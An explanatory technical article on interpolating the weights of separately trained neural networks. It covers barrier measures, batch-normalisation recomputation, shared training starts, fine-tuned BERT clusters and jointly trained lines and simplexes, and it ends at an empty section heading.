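# Interpolating the weights of separately trained neural networks: when the models on the line stay accurate

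## What it means to interpolate between two trained networks

Weight interpolation combines two trained neural networks into a new one. The two must share an architecture, so that each weight, or adjustable number, in one has a counterpart in the other. Taking a weighted average of every such pair gives a third network without further training. This network sometimes classifies images as well as the original two, or slightly better, and sometimes does no better than guessing. The result depends largely on how much training history the two networks share. Researchers apply the term "independently trained" to very different pairs, so the term alone doesn't show how much history a pair has in common.

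### Weights, training and the linear path

A network's weights are its adjustable numbers. An image classifier passes pixel values through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by some of the weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer gives one score for each possible label. All the weights can be listed in a single vector, θ, which is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Even a small image classifier has hundreds of thousands of weights.

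The loss measures how badly a network does on a set of examples. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, averaged over the examples. Training starts from random weights and lowers the loss by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD computes the direction in weight space in which the loss on a small batch of training examples falls fastest, moves the weights a short distance that way, and goes on to the next batch. The initial weights and the order of the examples are random, as are the crops and flips that many training recipes apply to images. Two runs that differ only in their random seed therefore end at different points in weight space. Fine-tuning is the same procedure started from the weights of a trained network, usually on a new or smaller dataset.

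The linear path between two trained networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂, called the endpoints, consists of the networks with weights (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, for α from 0 to 1. The midpoint is at α = 0.5. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the endpoints but does not optimize the networks between them.

A network with only two weights, u and v, shows how interpolation can fail. The network multiplies its input x by u and then by v, so its output is uvx. Suppose the correct output is x. The weights (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) both give this output exactly, but their midpoint, (2.125, 2.125), multiplies the input by about 4.5. Averaging two networks' weights is different from averaging their outputs because each layer's weights multiply the output of the layer before.

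### Measuring the barrier

The barrier is how far loss or error on the linear path rises above the level of the endpoints. Two definitions of "the level of the endpoints" are in common use. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, who wanted to know whether two runs from a common starting point reach the same region of weight space, took the worst point on the path and subtracted the mean of the two endpoint values. Writing E(α) for the error at α:

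B = max over α of E(α) − ½[E(0) + E(1)]

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, compared each point with the straight line drawn between the endpoint values, and took the largest gap:

B = max over α of { E(α) − [(1 − α)E(0) + αE(1)] }

Suppose the endpoints have errors of 8% and 10%, and the error on the path peaks at 12% at α = 0.8, where the gap to the straight line is also largest. The mean of the endpoint errors is 9%, so the first barrier is 3.0 points. The straight line at α = 0.8 is at 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6%, so the second barrier is 2.4 points. If the same peak were at α = 0.2, nearer the better network, the second barrier would be 3.6 points and the first would still be 3.0.

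The two definitions agree when the endpoints are equally good, but otherwise they can disagree about whether there is a barrier at all. If the error rises steadily from 5% at one end to 15% at the other, the first definition gives a barrier of 5 points and the second gives zero. Entezari and colleagues preferred the second because a steady rise in error from a good network to a worse one is hardly an obstacle. Frankle and colleagues were comparing runs of the same training recipe, whose errors barely differed, so they did not face this problem.

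Two networks have linear mode connectivity (LMC) when the barrier between them is close to zero ("mode" is the field's word for a well-trained solution). The threshold for "close" is a convention. Frankle and colleagues evaluated 30 values of α and accepted a rise in error of less than 2 percentage points. Two networks whose errors differ by more than 4 points always fail this test, because the worse one is already more than 2 points above their average. Entezari and colleagues reported only the midpoint, where the value came within 0.0001 of the maximum in their experiments, but this shortcut would miss much of a peak at α = 0.8. A basin is a region of low loss that contains the straight line between any two of its points, and researchers often describe linearly connected networks as lying in the same basin.

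It also matters whether the vertical axis shows loss or accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which label has the highest score, while cross-entropy depends on how much probability the correct label gets. With two labels, a fall in the correct label's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 makes a right answer wrong but adds only 0.04 to the loss on that example. If this happened to 15% of the test images, accuracy would drop by 15 points and the average loss would rise by 0.006. Loss can also change while accuracy stays the same. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a positive factor, its inverse temperature γ, changes its confidence but never its predicted label. With scores of 2 for the correct label and 0 for the other, the loss is 0.13, and setting γ = 0.5 raises it to 0.31.

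Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, observed the first kind of disagreement in practice. They trained pairs of networks from identical initial weights on different subsets of the data, and in some cases found loss barriers of 0.1 to 1 alongside accuracy drops of up to 15%. They call these barriers small, which is reasonable for 0.1 but less so for 1, since guessing uniformly among ten labels gives a loss of 2.3. On some paths, the loss was lower in the middle than at either end but still had a bump, where accuracy dipped. Both standard definitions can miss a bump like this, so they measured it from the neighbouring low point instead.

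### Recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics

Some reported barriers are partly an artefact of how the interpolated network's batch normalisation statistics were set. Batch normalisation, which many image classifiers use, keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale. For each hidden unit (one of the intermediate values that a layer computes), it subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a trainable scale and shift. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch. The software also keeps running averages of them, which the network uses as constants at test time. An interpolated network has no running averages of its own, and averaging those of the endpoints gives the wrong mean and standard deviation.

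Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, worked out why. At the midpoint, a unit in the first layer takes the value (X₁ + X₂)/2, where X₁ and X₂ are the values of the same unit in the two endpoints. If both have variance V and their correlation is ρ, the average has variance

(½ + ½ρ)V

This equals V only if ρ = 1. Jordan and colleagues typically found ρ of about 0.4, even after reordering the hidden units of one network to match the other's, which gives a variance of 0.7V. The averaged statistics still give a variance of V, so the normalisation step divides by too much and passes on a signal that is too weak. The derivation holds strictly only for the first layer, but we would expect the loss to compound with depth, and the measurements support this. In the final layers of interpolated VGG and ResNet-50 networks, two standard image classifiers, the variance had fallen more than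 tenfold, which leaves a network hardly able to distinguish one input from another.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, corrected the batch-normalisation statistics by running the data through each interpolated network once more and remeasuring the means and standard deviations. This takes little compute and leaves θ unchanged, so the network stays on the linear path. For two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, Jordan and colleagues found that recomputation raised midpoint accuracy from below 1% to 53.2%, with the hidden units reordered in both cases. The endpoints scored about 77%, so a large barrier remained, but stale statistics had caused two-thirds of the apparent barrier. Layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from each input as it arrives, suffers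 much less from this problem. At the midpoint of two wide ResNet-20s, again after reordering, the layer-normalised version scored 90.3% with no correction and the batch-normalised version 32.3%. A barrier measured on batch-normalised networks without recomputation is therefore hard to interpret.

### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

An older way to combine networks leaves their weights alone. An ensemble runs several networks on the same input and averages their outputs. If f(x, θ) is the output of a network with weights θ on input x, then an ensemble of two computes

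½[f(x, θ₁) + f(x, θ₂)]

whereas the midpoint of the linear path computes

f(x, ½(θ₁ + θ₂))

For the toy network above, averaging the outputs gives x, which is correct, and averaging the weights gives about 4.5x. Real networks behave similarly. Wortsman, Horton and colleagues (2021) report in *Learning Neural Network Subspaces* that, for two networks from full, separate training runs, averaging the outputs improves accuracy, while averaging the weights produces a network no more accurate than an untrained one.

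Functional diversity is the degree to which networks of similar accuracy make different errors. It helps ensembles because the other members can outvote one member's mistake. Garipov and colleagues found that two separately trained ResNet-164 classifiers gave different answers on 20% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. A single network had an error rate of 21.5%, an ensemble of two had 19.0%, and an ensemble of three had 18.6%.

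An ensemble of three networks keeps all three in memory and runs each of them on every input. A weight average is a single network, so using it takes only the memory and compute of one network, however many were averaged. This saving is the practical reason for wanting models in the middle of the line to be accurate.

### Three things that "independently trained" can mean

Networks with separate starts begin from different random weights and share no training steps, though they may share an architecture, a dataset and a training recipe. Models on the line between them normally lose accuracy. For such pairs trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), Garipov and colleagues found that test error along the line rose to 90% for VGG-16, which is the error rate of random guessing, to 80% for a ResNet and to 66% for a wide ResNet.

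Two networks have a shared start when both begin as copies of the same partly trained or pretrained network and are then trained separately. A model soup, for example, is a single network whose weights are the average of the weights of several networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. In the limiting case, two runs share their random initial weights but no training steps. Except in small networks, this is usually too little sharing for the models on the line between them to stay accurate.

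In the third case, which *Learning Neural Network Subspaces* studies, the endpoints are trained jointly. Wortsman and colleagues draw two sets of random weights separately, just as for separate starts, but update both in a single training run. Each step picks a random α, computes the loss of the network at that point on the line, and adjusts both endpoints. The networks on the line end up accurate because the training lowered the loss along it. This result is therefore not evidence that straight low-loss lines join networks trained separately, and Wortsman and colleagues state that no such line exists for ordinary separate runs.

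Published work uses "independently trained" for more than one of these cases. Crisostomi (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, describes the whole field as combining "independently trained neural networks", and includes both networks with different initialisations and networks fine-tuned from one base model. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, object to this broad usage and reserve the phrase for networks trained from different random seeds with no reordering afterwards. They cite an ImageNet result that researchers had presented as a connection between independent networks, although both endpoints were fine-tuned from one pretrained ResNet-50. The stricter usage is safer because the networks between the endpoints are not accurate for ordinary separate starts, are usually accurate for networks fine-tuned from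 one base model, and are accurate by design for joint training.

### Curved paths

Researchers have known since 2018 that curved paths of low loss can join separately started networks even when the straight line between them has a high barrier. Garipov and colleagues trained a path with a single bend. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, gradually bent a straight line to lower its high points; on their deep networks the average rise in test error was at most 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, extended the paths to multi-dimensional regions joining many networks. The early evidence now looks weaker than its reputation suggests. Tian and colleagues report that a bug in the training script of Garipov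 and colleagues had confined their results to endpoints lying close together, and four repeat runs of the Draxler method gave peak training losses of 0.5 to 1.5, where the original paper had reported 0.03 for ResNet-20. Their own method, which moves one layer at a time and retrains after each small move, worked consistently across seeds and on newer designs, including EfficientNet and a compact transformer. In August, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, applied the approach to an image-generating diffusion model and a small model that matches images with text. The diffusion model's training loss stayed level along the path, but its images were generally worse there than at the ends. By October, *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) had added small models trained on modular arithmetic.

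A low-loss curve can connect two networks even when the loss is high on the straight line between them. Similarly, a horseshoe is connected, but the straight line between its ends lies partly outside it. In the toy network, the curve from (4, ¼) through (1, 1) to (¼, 4) keeps the product uv equal to 1, so the loss is zero along it, while the straight line between the same endpoints passes through points of high loss. A low-loss path can also consist of two straight segments that meet at a bend. The network at the bend is then linearly connected to both endpoints, even though the endpoints are not linearly connected to each other.

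Draxler and colleagues give a slightly more complex example. A network with two hidden neurons can compute XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Swapping the neurons, along with their connections, gives a network that computes the same function from a different point in weight space. Every path between the two points passes through networks that misclassify at least one input. If both networks also have a third, unused neuron, it can replace one of the pair while the others change roles, so the swap can be made in steps without any errors. The straight line still fails because it makes all the changes at once. At its midpoint, the two working neurons are identical and the third is still unused, so the network in effect has a single hidden neuron, and no single neuron of this kind can compute XOR.

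Finding a curve also requires a search, which Draxler and colleagues estimate takes about as much computation as training the network once. A point on the straight line requires only averaging the weights and, if the network uses batch normalisation, a pass over the data.

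## Networks that share a starting point

Two networks that share only their random initial weights usually have a high barrier between them, but briefly sharing early training as well usually removes it. Frankle and colleagues found this in 2020 by splitting training runs in two at different points, a procedure they called instability analysis.

### Splitting a training run in two

Instability analysis begins by training a network for k steps from random weights and then copying it. Each copy then trains to the end with its own random order of examples, crops and flips, and the experimenter measures the barrier between the two finished networks. Repeating this for different values of k shows how much shared training the copies need to avoid a barrier. At k = 0 they share only their initial weights, and when k is the full length of training they are identical, so the barrier is zero.

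Frankle and colleagues tried this on five image classifiers, averaging nine measurements for each value of k. At k = 0, only LeNet, a small network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, stayed accurate. Its error rose by less than one percentage point along the line, while error for the other four rose to the level of random guessing. Size alone cannot explain the difference, because LeNet has 266,000 weights and ResNet-20, one of the other four, has 274,000. LeNet is also shallower than ResNet-20, was trained with a different optimiser, and had a much easier task in MNIST than ResNet-20 had in CIFAR-10, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

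The table gives the point from which the barrier in test error stayed below their threshold of 2 percentage points.

| Network and dataset | Barrier vanishes from | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | step 0 | 0% | untrained | 1.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
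| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |

A larger k also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which could by itself explain the shrinking barrier. To check, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule after the split and trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps, regardless of k. The barriers were the same. The barrier therefore depends on the state of the network at the split rather than on the amount of training that remains.

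Judging by their test errors, the networks are far from finished at that point. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 are still closer to their initial weights than to their final ones. By the end of training, two copies of either network are separated by more than half the distance that a network travels over the whole of training, yet every network on the line between them is about as accurate as the copies themselves. For ResNet-50, the separation is about a quarter of that distance. Copies with a shared start therefore end up in the same wide basin without being nearly identical.

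These results are for test error. On the training images, ResNet-50 needed a longer period of shared training, and the barrier for Inception-v3 stayed above the threshold at every k tested. Networks interpolated between two Inception-v3 copies can thus classify new images about as well as the copies do while fitting the training images less well.

Frankle and colleagues had developed the method to study pruned networks, in which most weights are fixed at zero. They trained a network, removed its smallest weights, returned the rest to their values at step k and trained again. Copies of a ResNet-20 pruned to 16.8% of its weights and returned to step 0 had a high barrier between them and ended 3.2 points less accurate than the full network. There was no barrier when the weights were returned to step 500 or later, and accuracy recovered at about the same step. With a lower learning rate, pruned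 ResNet-20s had no barrier even when returned to step 0. The learning rate therefore affects how much training the copies must share to avoid a barrier, at least in sparse networks.

### Why the same initial weights are not enough

In instability analysis the copies see different batches at every step after the split, so the experiment doesn't show how small a difference is enough to separate them. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed this randomness. They copied a network, made one small change to the weights of one copy, and trained both on the same batches with the same crops and flips. For ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, a change at initialisation about 0.01% as large as the initial weights produced a large barrier in training loss, as did changing a single weight. The same changes had a much smaller effect when made after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through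 training, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the initial weights, produced a barrier.

The two-weight network with output uvx, where the correct output is x, shows how this can happen. If both weights start at 0.001, gradient descent raises them both to 1. If u starts 0.003 lower, at −0.002, both weights end up at about −1. Both solutions are correct, but their midpoint is close to (0, 0), which gives an output of zero for every input. Once the first run has reached (0.5, 0.5), lowering u by 0.003 has little effect, and training ends near (1, 1) with or without the change.

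The two solutions in the toy example compute the same function, which makes it simpler than the real case. Kwok and colleagues checked whether their copies had learned the same units in a different order. Reordering the hidden units of one copy to match the other did not lower the barrier. A better matching method might find an ordering that does, but the copies' internal signals had also diverged, according to a similarity measure that does not depend on the order of the units. It is therefore more likely that a tiny early change leads to a different function.

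How sensitive training is depends on the recipe. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 20% of training instead of the first 2%, and using batches four times as large, each lowered the barriers. A wider, shallower network lowered them most, but even combining it with the slower increase in learning rate left barriers after a change at initialisation. Adam, an optimiser that scales the step separately for each weight, made training more sensitive than plain SGD did.

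The evidence on how optimisers affect interpolation between language models comes from networks with separate starting points. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) separately trained pairs of small GPT-2 models with either AdamW (a variant of Adam) or Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. They appear to have aligned the two networks' internal units before interpolating. A barrier in validation loss remained on the straight line with both optimisers, ranging across five text datasets from 0.26 to 0.45 for AdamW pairs and from 0.18 to 0.43 for Muon pairs. The largest gap between the optimisers was 0.08, on the dataset with the lowest barriers. The experiment does not show what would happen with two copies of one partly trained model.

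### Averaging five branches and mixing weight by weight

An average of many branches can be inaccurate even when the barriers between every pair are low. The average of five networks, for example, lies on none of the ten lines between them. In an appendix to *Learning Neural Network Subspaces*, Wortsman and colleagues tested this case by training five networks that shared their first k epochs. The results were similar to those for two networks. The average was as accurate as an ordinarily trained network when the shared period was very short, and more accurate when it was somewhat longer.

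They also left the line in another way. Ordinary interpolation uses one α for the whole network. Wortsman and colleagues drew a separate random α for each layer, and then a separate one for each weight:

θᵢ = (1 − αᵢ)θ₁,ᵢ + αᵢθ₂,ᵢ

Here i indexes the weights, and each αᵢ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The possible mixtures fill a box with one dimension per weight, and the endpoints are two opposite corners. This is a much harder test than the straight line, because mixing each weight separately breaks up any coordination between weights that holds only along the line. When the two networks shared at least half of their training epochs, the per-weight mixtures matched the accuracy of standard training.

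Wortsman and colleagues conclude that every network in the box does so, but random sampling supports the slightly weaker claim that typical mixtures do. The variance of each αᵢ is 1/12, so with many weights almost every random mixture lies about √(1/12) ≈ 0.29 of the endpoint distance from the midpoint. The corners of the box, where each weight comes entirely from one endpoint or the other, are 0.5 of that distance from the midpoint, so sampling almost never reaches them.

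### Pretrained models as a shared start

Fine-tuning several copies of a pretrained model has the same structure as instability analysis. Pretraining is the shared part of training and each fine-tuning run is a branch, though the task usually changes at the split. If pretraining has taken the network past its sensitive early period, we should expect the fine-tuned copies to stay in the same basin.

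Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested this with ResNet-50s. They fine-tuned pairs from a single ImageNet model and trained other pairs from random weights. One task was to detect five conditions in chest X-rays. The other three were to recognise 345 kinds of object in photographs, clip art or quick sketches. Each task had 50,000 training images. The networks had no batch normalisation, so outdated statistics cannot have caused any of the barriers.

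The fine-tuned pairs generally had no barrier, and some networks on the line did slightly better than both ends. The pairs trained from random weights had clear barriers. Starting both members of a pair from the same random weights made these barriers only slightly smaller, which agrees with the result of Frankle and colleagues at k = 0. On the X-rays, there was a small barrier even between the best and final versions of a network from a single run if the run had started from random weights, but none if the network had been fine-tuned.

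Fine-tuned pairs may avoid a barrier partly because fine-tuning moves the weights so little, but distance can't be the whole explanation. On clip art, the fine-tuned networks ended 178 apart and the networks trained from random weights 822 apart. But each fine-tuned network was only 157 from the pretrained weights, so the two had moved in substantially different directions. On the X-rays, the distances were much closer to each other, at 200 and 255, yet only the networks trained from random weights had a barrier.

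The length of pretraining should matter too, if it plays the role of k. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned from successive pretraining checkpoints and found that accuracy on the new task stopped improving well before pretraining ended. They inferred that the network had by then entered its final basin, though accuracy is only indirect evidence of that. Kwok and colleagues measured barriers directly. They pretrained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned copies on CIFAR-10, with a small change to one copy. After 0.24% of pretraining, the copies separated about as easily as in training from random weights. After full pretraining, they were much more stable. Pretraining on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 gave less stability, so the choice of tasks matters too.

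### Fine-tuned models that end in different basins

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that text classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are not always linearly mode connected. Researchers had widely assumed that a shared pretrained model was enough, based on evidence that came almost entirely from images. The classifiers all started from the same pretrained BERT, a language model that represents sentences for use in other tasks. Those fine-tuned on the same dataset differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the initial weights of a new output layer.

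In one of the tasks, MNLI, a model must decide whether a first sentence implies a second. It can often get the right answer by a shortcut, such as answering yes whenever the two sentences use the same words. This fails on a pair like "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". Models with similar accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples differ greatly on test sets made of such pairs. Juneja and colleagues took the five models that did best on a test set of this kind and the five that did worst, and interpolated between them. On ordinary MNLI examples, they found little or no barrier in loss between models in the same group, but large barriers between models from different groups, where accuracy also fell along the line.

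To compare all the models, they defined the convexity gap as the largest barrier between any two points on a line, including points between its ends. It therefore also counts bumps in the middle of a valley. Grouping the models by this measure gave two clusters. Models in the smaller cluster relied on shared words regardless of order. Those in the larger one used sentence structure, but many had their own shortcut of accepting any second sentence that formed a complete grammatical part of the first. Neither cluster's strategy is therefore simply the correct one. Models fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions also fell into clusters that predicted how they handled changes in word order.

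Longer fine-tuning did not generally bring the models together. On the duplicate-question task, models near the edge of the word-matching cluster sometimes drifted towards the other cluster, but those near the middle of either cluster moved further in. The clusters did not seem to result from differences in the order of units. When Juneja and colleagues applied a matching algorithm to the units within each attention head, the best match it found was the order they already had. The random output layers alone can't explain the clusters either, since they also differed between connected models.

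The link between basin and shortcut is still a correlation. The two MNLI clusters also differed in accuracy on ordinary examples, so the barriers could partly reflect a difference in how well the models had learned the task. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana et al., 2023) reports a similar pattern for image classifiers, with barriers between networks that rely on different features of the input. The effect is therefore less likely to be specific to BERT or to text.

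More pretraining does not reliably solve the problem. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps, again with a small change to one copy. On two of the five language tasks, the copies from the last checkpoint had the largest barriers. They suggest that the model may have become too specialised to its pretraining data, but they did not test this. Longer shared training lowered the barrier for every network in instability analysis, where the task stays the same, but it does not always do so when the task changes at the split.

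### Training the copies on different data

In most of these experiments, the copies see the same examples in a different order. In practice, people may want to combine models trained on different data, for instance when two hospitals cannot share their records. Hepburn and colleagues started two copies from the same random weights, with no shared training, and gave each copy a different half of a dataset. They ordered the examples so that each batch contained the same labels in both runs. With batches of 32 images, the difference in images was enough to make all the networks except those with a single hidden layer lose substantial accuracy on the line between the copies.

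Larger batches and lower learning rates removed many of these barriers. Hepburn and colleagues explain this with an earlier estimate of the noise in SGD,

g = ε(N/B − 1)

where ε is the learning rate, N the number of training examples and B the batch size. With 25,000 images and a learning rate of 0.001, going from batches of 32 to batches of 1,024 lowers g from 0.78 to 0.023. They treat the difference between the two halves of the data as a further source of noise, which the same settings should reduce. For ResNets on MNIST, the barrier did shrink steadily as the batch grew or the learning rate fell, until the copies were linearly connected from k = 0. But for ResNets and VGGs these settings also left the training loss higher. Some of the copies may have stayed connected because they had learned less, which would make the result less useful.

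Splitting the classes unevenly between the two copies made it harder to keep them connected. When one copy trained on 20% of the images of five classes and 80% of the other five, and the second copy on the reverse, ResNets had barriers under settings that had kept them connected with balanced halves. Simple fully connected networks and an 11-layer VGG stayed connected, but deeper VGGs did not. Pixel scaling also mattered for fully connected networks without batch normalisation, which stayed connected when the values were centred on zero but not when they ran from 0 to 1.

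Hepburn and colleagues trained copies of a VGG-like network on satellite images taken at different wavelengths of light, then tested the interpolated networks between them on both kinds of image. Here too, the loss barriers were close to zero, but average precision, a measure of how well the network ranks the correct labels, still dropped. The drop was larger when the wavelengths were further apart, and smaller when the copies trained on overlapping combinations of wavelengths.

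Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model appear to stay accurate along the line even when their training data differ more. Neyshabur and colleagues interpolated between networks fine-tuned from one ImageNet model on different kinds of picture, such as clip art and photographs. Accuracy rose in the middle of the line. But they measured it on one kind of picture at a time, so the result does not show that a single network in the middle matches each fine-tuned network on the kind of picture it was trained on.

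## Training a whole line or simplex of networks at once

When one training run updates both endpoints, as in the method of Wortsman and colleagues, the networks between them can stay accurate even though the endpoints start from different random weights.

### How one update moves both endpoints

Training begins with two sets of random weights, θ₁ and θ₂, drawn separately in the usual way. Each batch of examples then leads to one update:

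1. Draw α at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.
2. Form the network with weights θ = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂ and run the batch through it.
3. Compute the gradient G of the loss with respect to θ, as in ordinary training.
4. Update θ₁ using (1 − α)G and θ₂ using αG.

The factors in the last step come from the chain rule, since a small change in θ₁ changes θ by 1 − α times as much. Over many batches, the updates lower the average loss on the line,

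L(θ₁, θ₂) = E[ℓ(f(x, (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂), y)]

where ℓ is the loss, y is the correct label, and E is the average over the training examples and over α. Wortsman and colleagues also add a term of strength β, normally 1, that pushes the endpoints apart.

Suppose the two-weight network with output uvx has endpoints θ₁ = (4, ¼) and θ₂ = (¼, 4), which both give the correct output x, and the loss is ½(uv − 1)². If the draw is α = 0.25, the network at that point has weights (3.06, 1.19), so it multiplies its input by 3.64 instead of 1, and the gradient is (3.13, 8.07). With a learning rate of 0.01 and no penalty, θ₁ takes 0.75 of an ordinary step, to (3.98, 0.19), and θ₂ takes 0.25 of one, to (0.24, 3.98). The network at α = 0.25 is now slightly better, multiplying its input by 3.46, but θ₁ now multiplies its input by 0.75 instead of the correct 1. Because improving the middle of the line can make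 the ends worse, training has to find endpoints that keep the loss low along the whole line.

This network has no such position with zero loss unless the line shrinks to a point, because the correct solutions lie on the curve uv = 1, which has no straight stretch. Adding a second hidden unit makes such a line possible. If the output is (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)x and both v₁ and v₂ are 1, then u = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1) are both correct, and so is every point on the line segment between them. Larger networks have many more spare weights, so they have more room for straight lines of low loss, but as Wortsman and colleagues point out, it isn't obvious that gradient descent should find one.

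The update rule partly explains why the line keeps its length, even though the average loss would be just as low if both endpoints sat at one good solution. Both endpoints move in the same direction, and the difference between them changes only by (1 − 2α)G times the learning rate. A draw near the midpoint therefore moves the line while barely shortening it. In *Paths and Ambient Spaces in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Dold, Kobialka and colleagues (2025) studied trained paths that reach a region where the loss is nearly flat. The gradients there are mostly noise, so the points that define the path drift apart at random, and their separation should grow with the square root of the number of steps. The researchers observed this growth in small networks trained on synthetic data. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, slowed or stopped the growth, and in extreme cases made the path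 collapse.

### Simplexes, curves and separate draws for each layer

The same procedure works with more than two endpoints. Three endpoints span a triangle and four a tetrahedron, and the general shape with m endpoints is called a simplex. Its networks have weights

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₘθₘ

where no αᵢ is negative and they add up to 1. Each endpoint receives the gradient multiplied by its own αᵢ. At the centre, which Wortsman and colleagues also call the midpoint, every αᵢ is 1/m.

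They also trained Bezier curves with a single bend,

θ = (1 − α)²θ₁ + 2α(1 − α)θ₃ + α²θ₂

in which θ₃ pulls the curve towards itself, although the curve does not pass through it. Garipov and colleagues had used the same kind of curve to join two finished networks, but here all three sets of weights start at random and move together. In a further variant, called layerwise training, each layer gets its own random α. Training then has to keep the loss low for mixtures in which one layer comes mostly from θ₁ and the next mostly from θ₂. This produced more accurate midpoints, but ensembles of networks from the two ends became less accurate.

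The extra computation per batch is small. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in every image, so a layer with p weights needs about bpwh multiplications for a batch of b images and an output of w × h positions. Mixing m sets of weights adds about p(m − 1) operations. For a line (m = 2), a batch of 128 images and an 8 × 8 output, that is roughly one extra operation for every 8,000. Memory must hold m sets of weights, but for these networks the intermediate values stored to compute the gradient take up much more space. Batch normalisation statistics, in networks that use them, also need to be recomputed at each α.

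### The midpoint compared with standard training

On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced 200-class version of ImageNet, networks on a large part of the line were at least as accurate as a network trained in the standard way for the same number of epochs. Accuracy was highest towards the middle. The network at the centre of a simplex with more endpoints was more accurate still, especially on Tiny-ImageNet.

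Standard training is not the strongest comparison for the midpoint, because a cheap form of weight averaging already improves on it. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, introduced stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages several points from a single run. A network first trains normally for all or most of its schedule. Training then continues with a learning rate that is either constant and fairly high or repeatedly falls and jumps back up, so that the weights keep moving around instead of settling. After each epoch or cycle, SWA adds the current weights θ to a running average of those collected so far:

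θ_avg ← (nθ_avg + θ)/(n + 1)

where n is the number of networks already in the average. Ten epochs of SWA raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet by 0.8 points, and the gains for three networks on CIFAR-100 exceeded 1.3 points.

Wortsman and colleagues compared the centre of a simplex with m endpoints to an SWA average of m checkpoints. With layerwise training, the simplex centre matched or beat SWA in every case. The comparison somewhat disadvantages SWA, because they limited it to m checkpoints so that both methods would store the same number of weights. SWA only needs to store the current weights and the running average, however many checkpoints it uses. Their SWA runs began averaging 40 epochs before the end of training, so they could have averaged about 40 checkpoints by taking one per epoch. The results show that a trained simplex has a good centre, but they are weaker evidence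 that it beats SWA as normally used.

Lines were harder to train on ImageNet. After 100 epochs, a line of WideResNet50s matched or exceeded standard training, but a line of ResNet50s was slightly less accurate than a standard ResNet50. When both were trained for 200 epochs, the ResNet50 line matched the standard network, and with longer training it was more accurate. A plausible reason is that the narrower network has less spare capacity, so training takes longer to find weights that work along the whole line. The longer training reduces the advantage of needing only one run, since a 200-epoch line takes about as much compute as two standard networks trained for 100 epochs each.

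### Ensembles of networks from opposite ends

An ensemble gains little from networks that make the same mistakes, and networks on one line might be expected to make the same ones. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured how often pairs of networks predict different labels. Networks trained from separate initializations had nearly orthogonal weights and often disagreed. Networks sampled around a single trained solution disagreed much less at the same accuracy, whichever of the four tested sampling methods was used. The gap was wider for harder datasets and stronger networks.

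Wortsman and colleagues tested the trained line by averaging the outputs of the networks at α and 1 − α. At α = 0.5 these are the same network, so there is no gain. Near the ends of the line, the ensemble approached the accuracy of an ensemble of two separately trained networks, and in some cases matched or exceeded it. Fort and colleagues had sampled networks from around a finished network, whereas the endpoints of this line were far apart throughout training. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, they finished about 127 apart, compared with about 173 for separately trained networks.

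An ensemble's accuracy depends more on where its members come from than on how many there are. Wortsman and colleagues found that an ensemble of six networks drawn at random from a simplex with six endpoints was less accurate than an ensemble of two networks from opposite ends of a line. Random draws tend to fall near the centre of a simplex. With m endpoints, their root-mean-square distance from the centre is 1/√(m + 1) times that of the endpoints, or about 38% for m = 6, so six random draws are likely to resemble one another.

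### Calibration, wrong labels and damaged images

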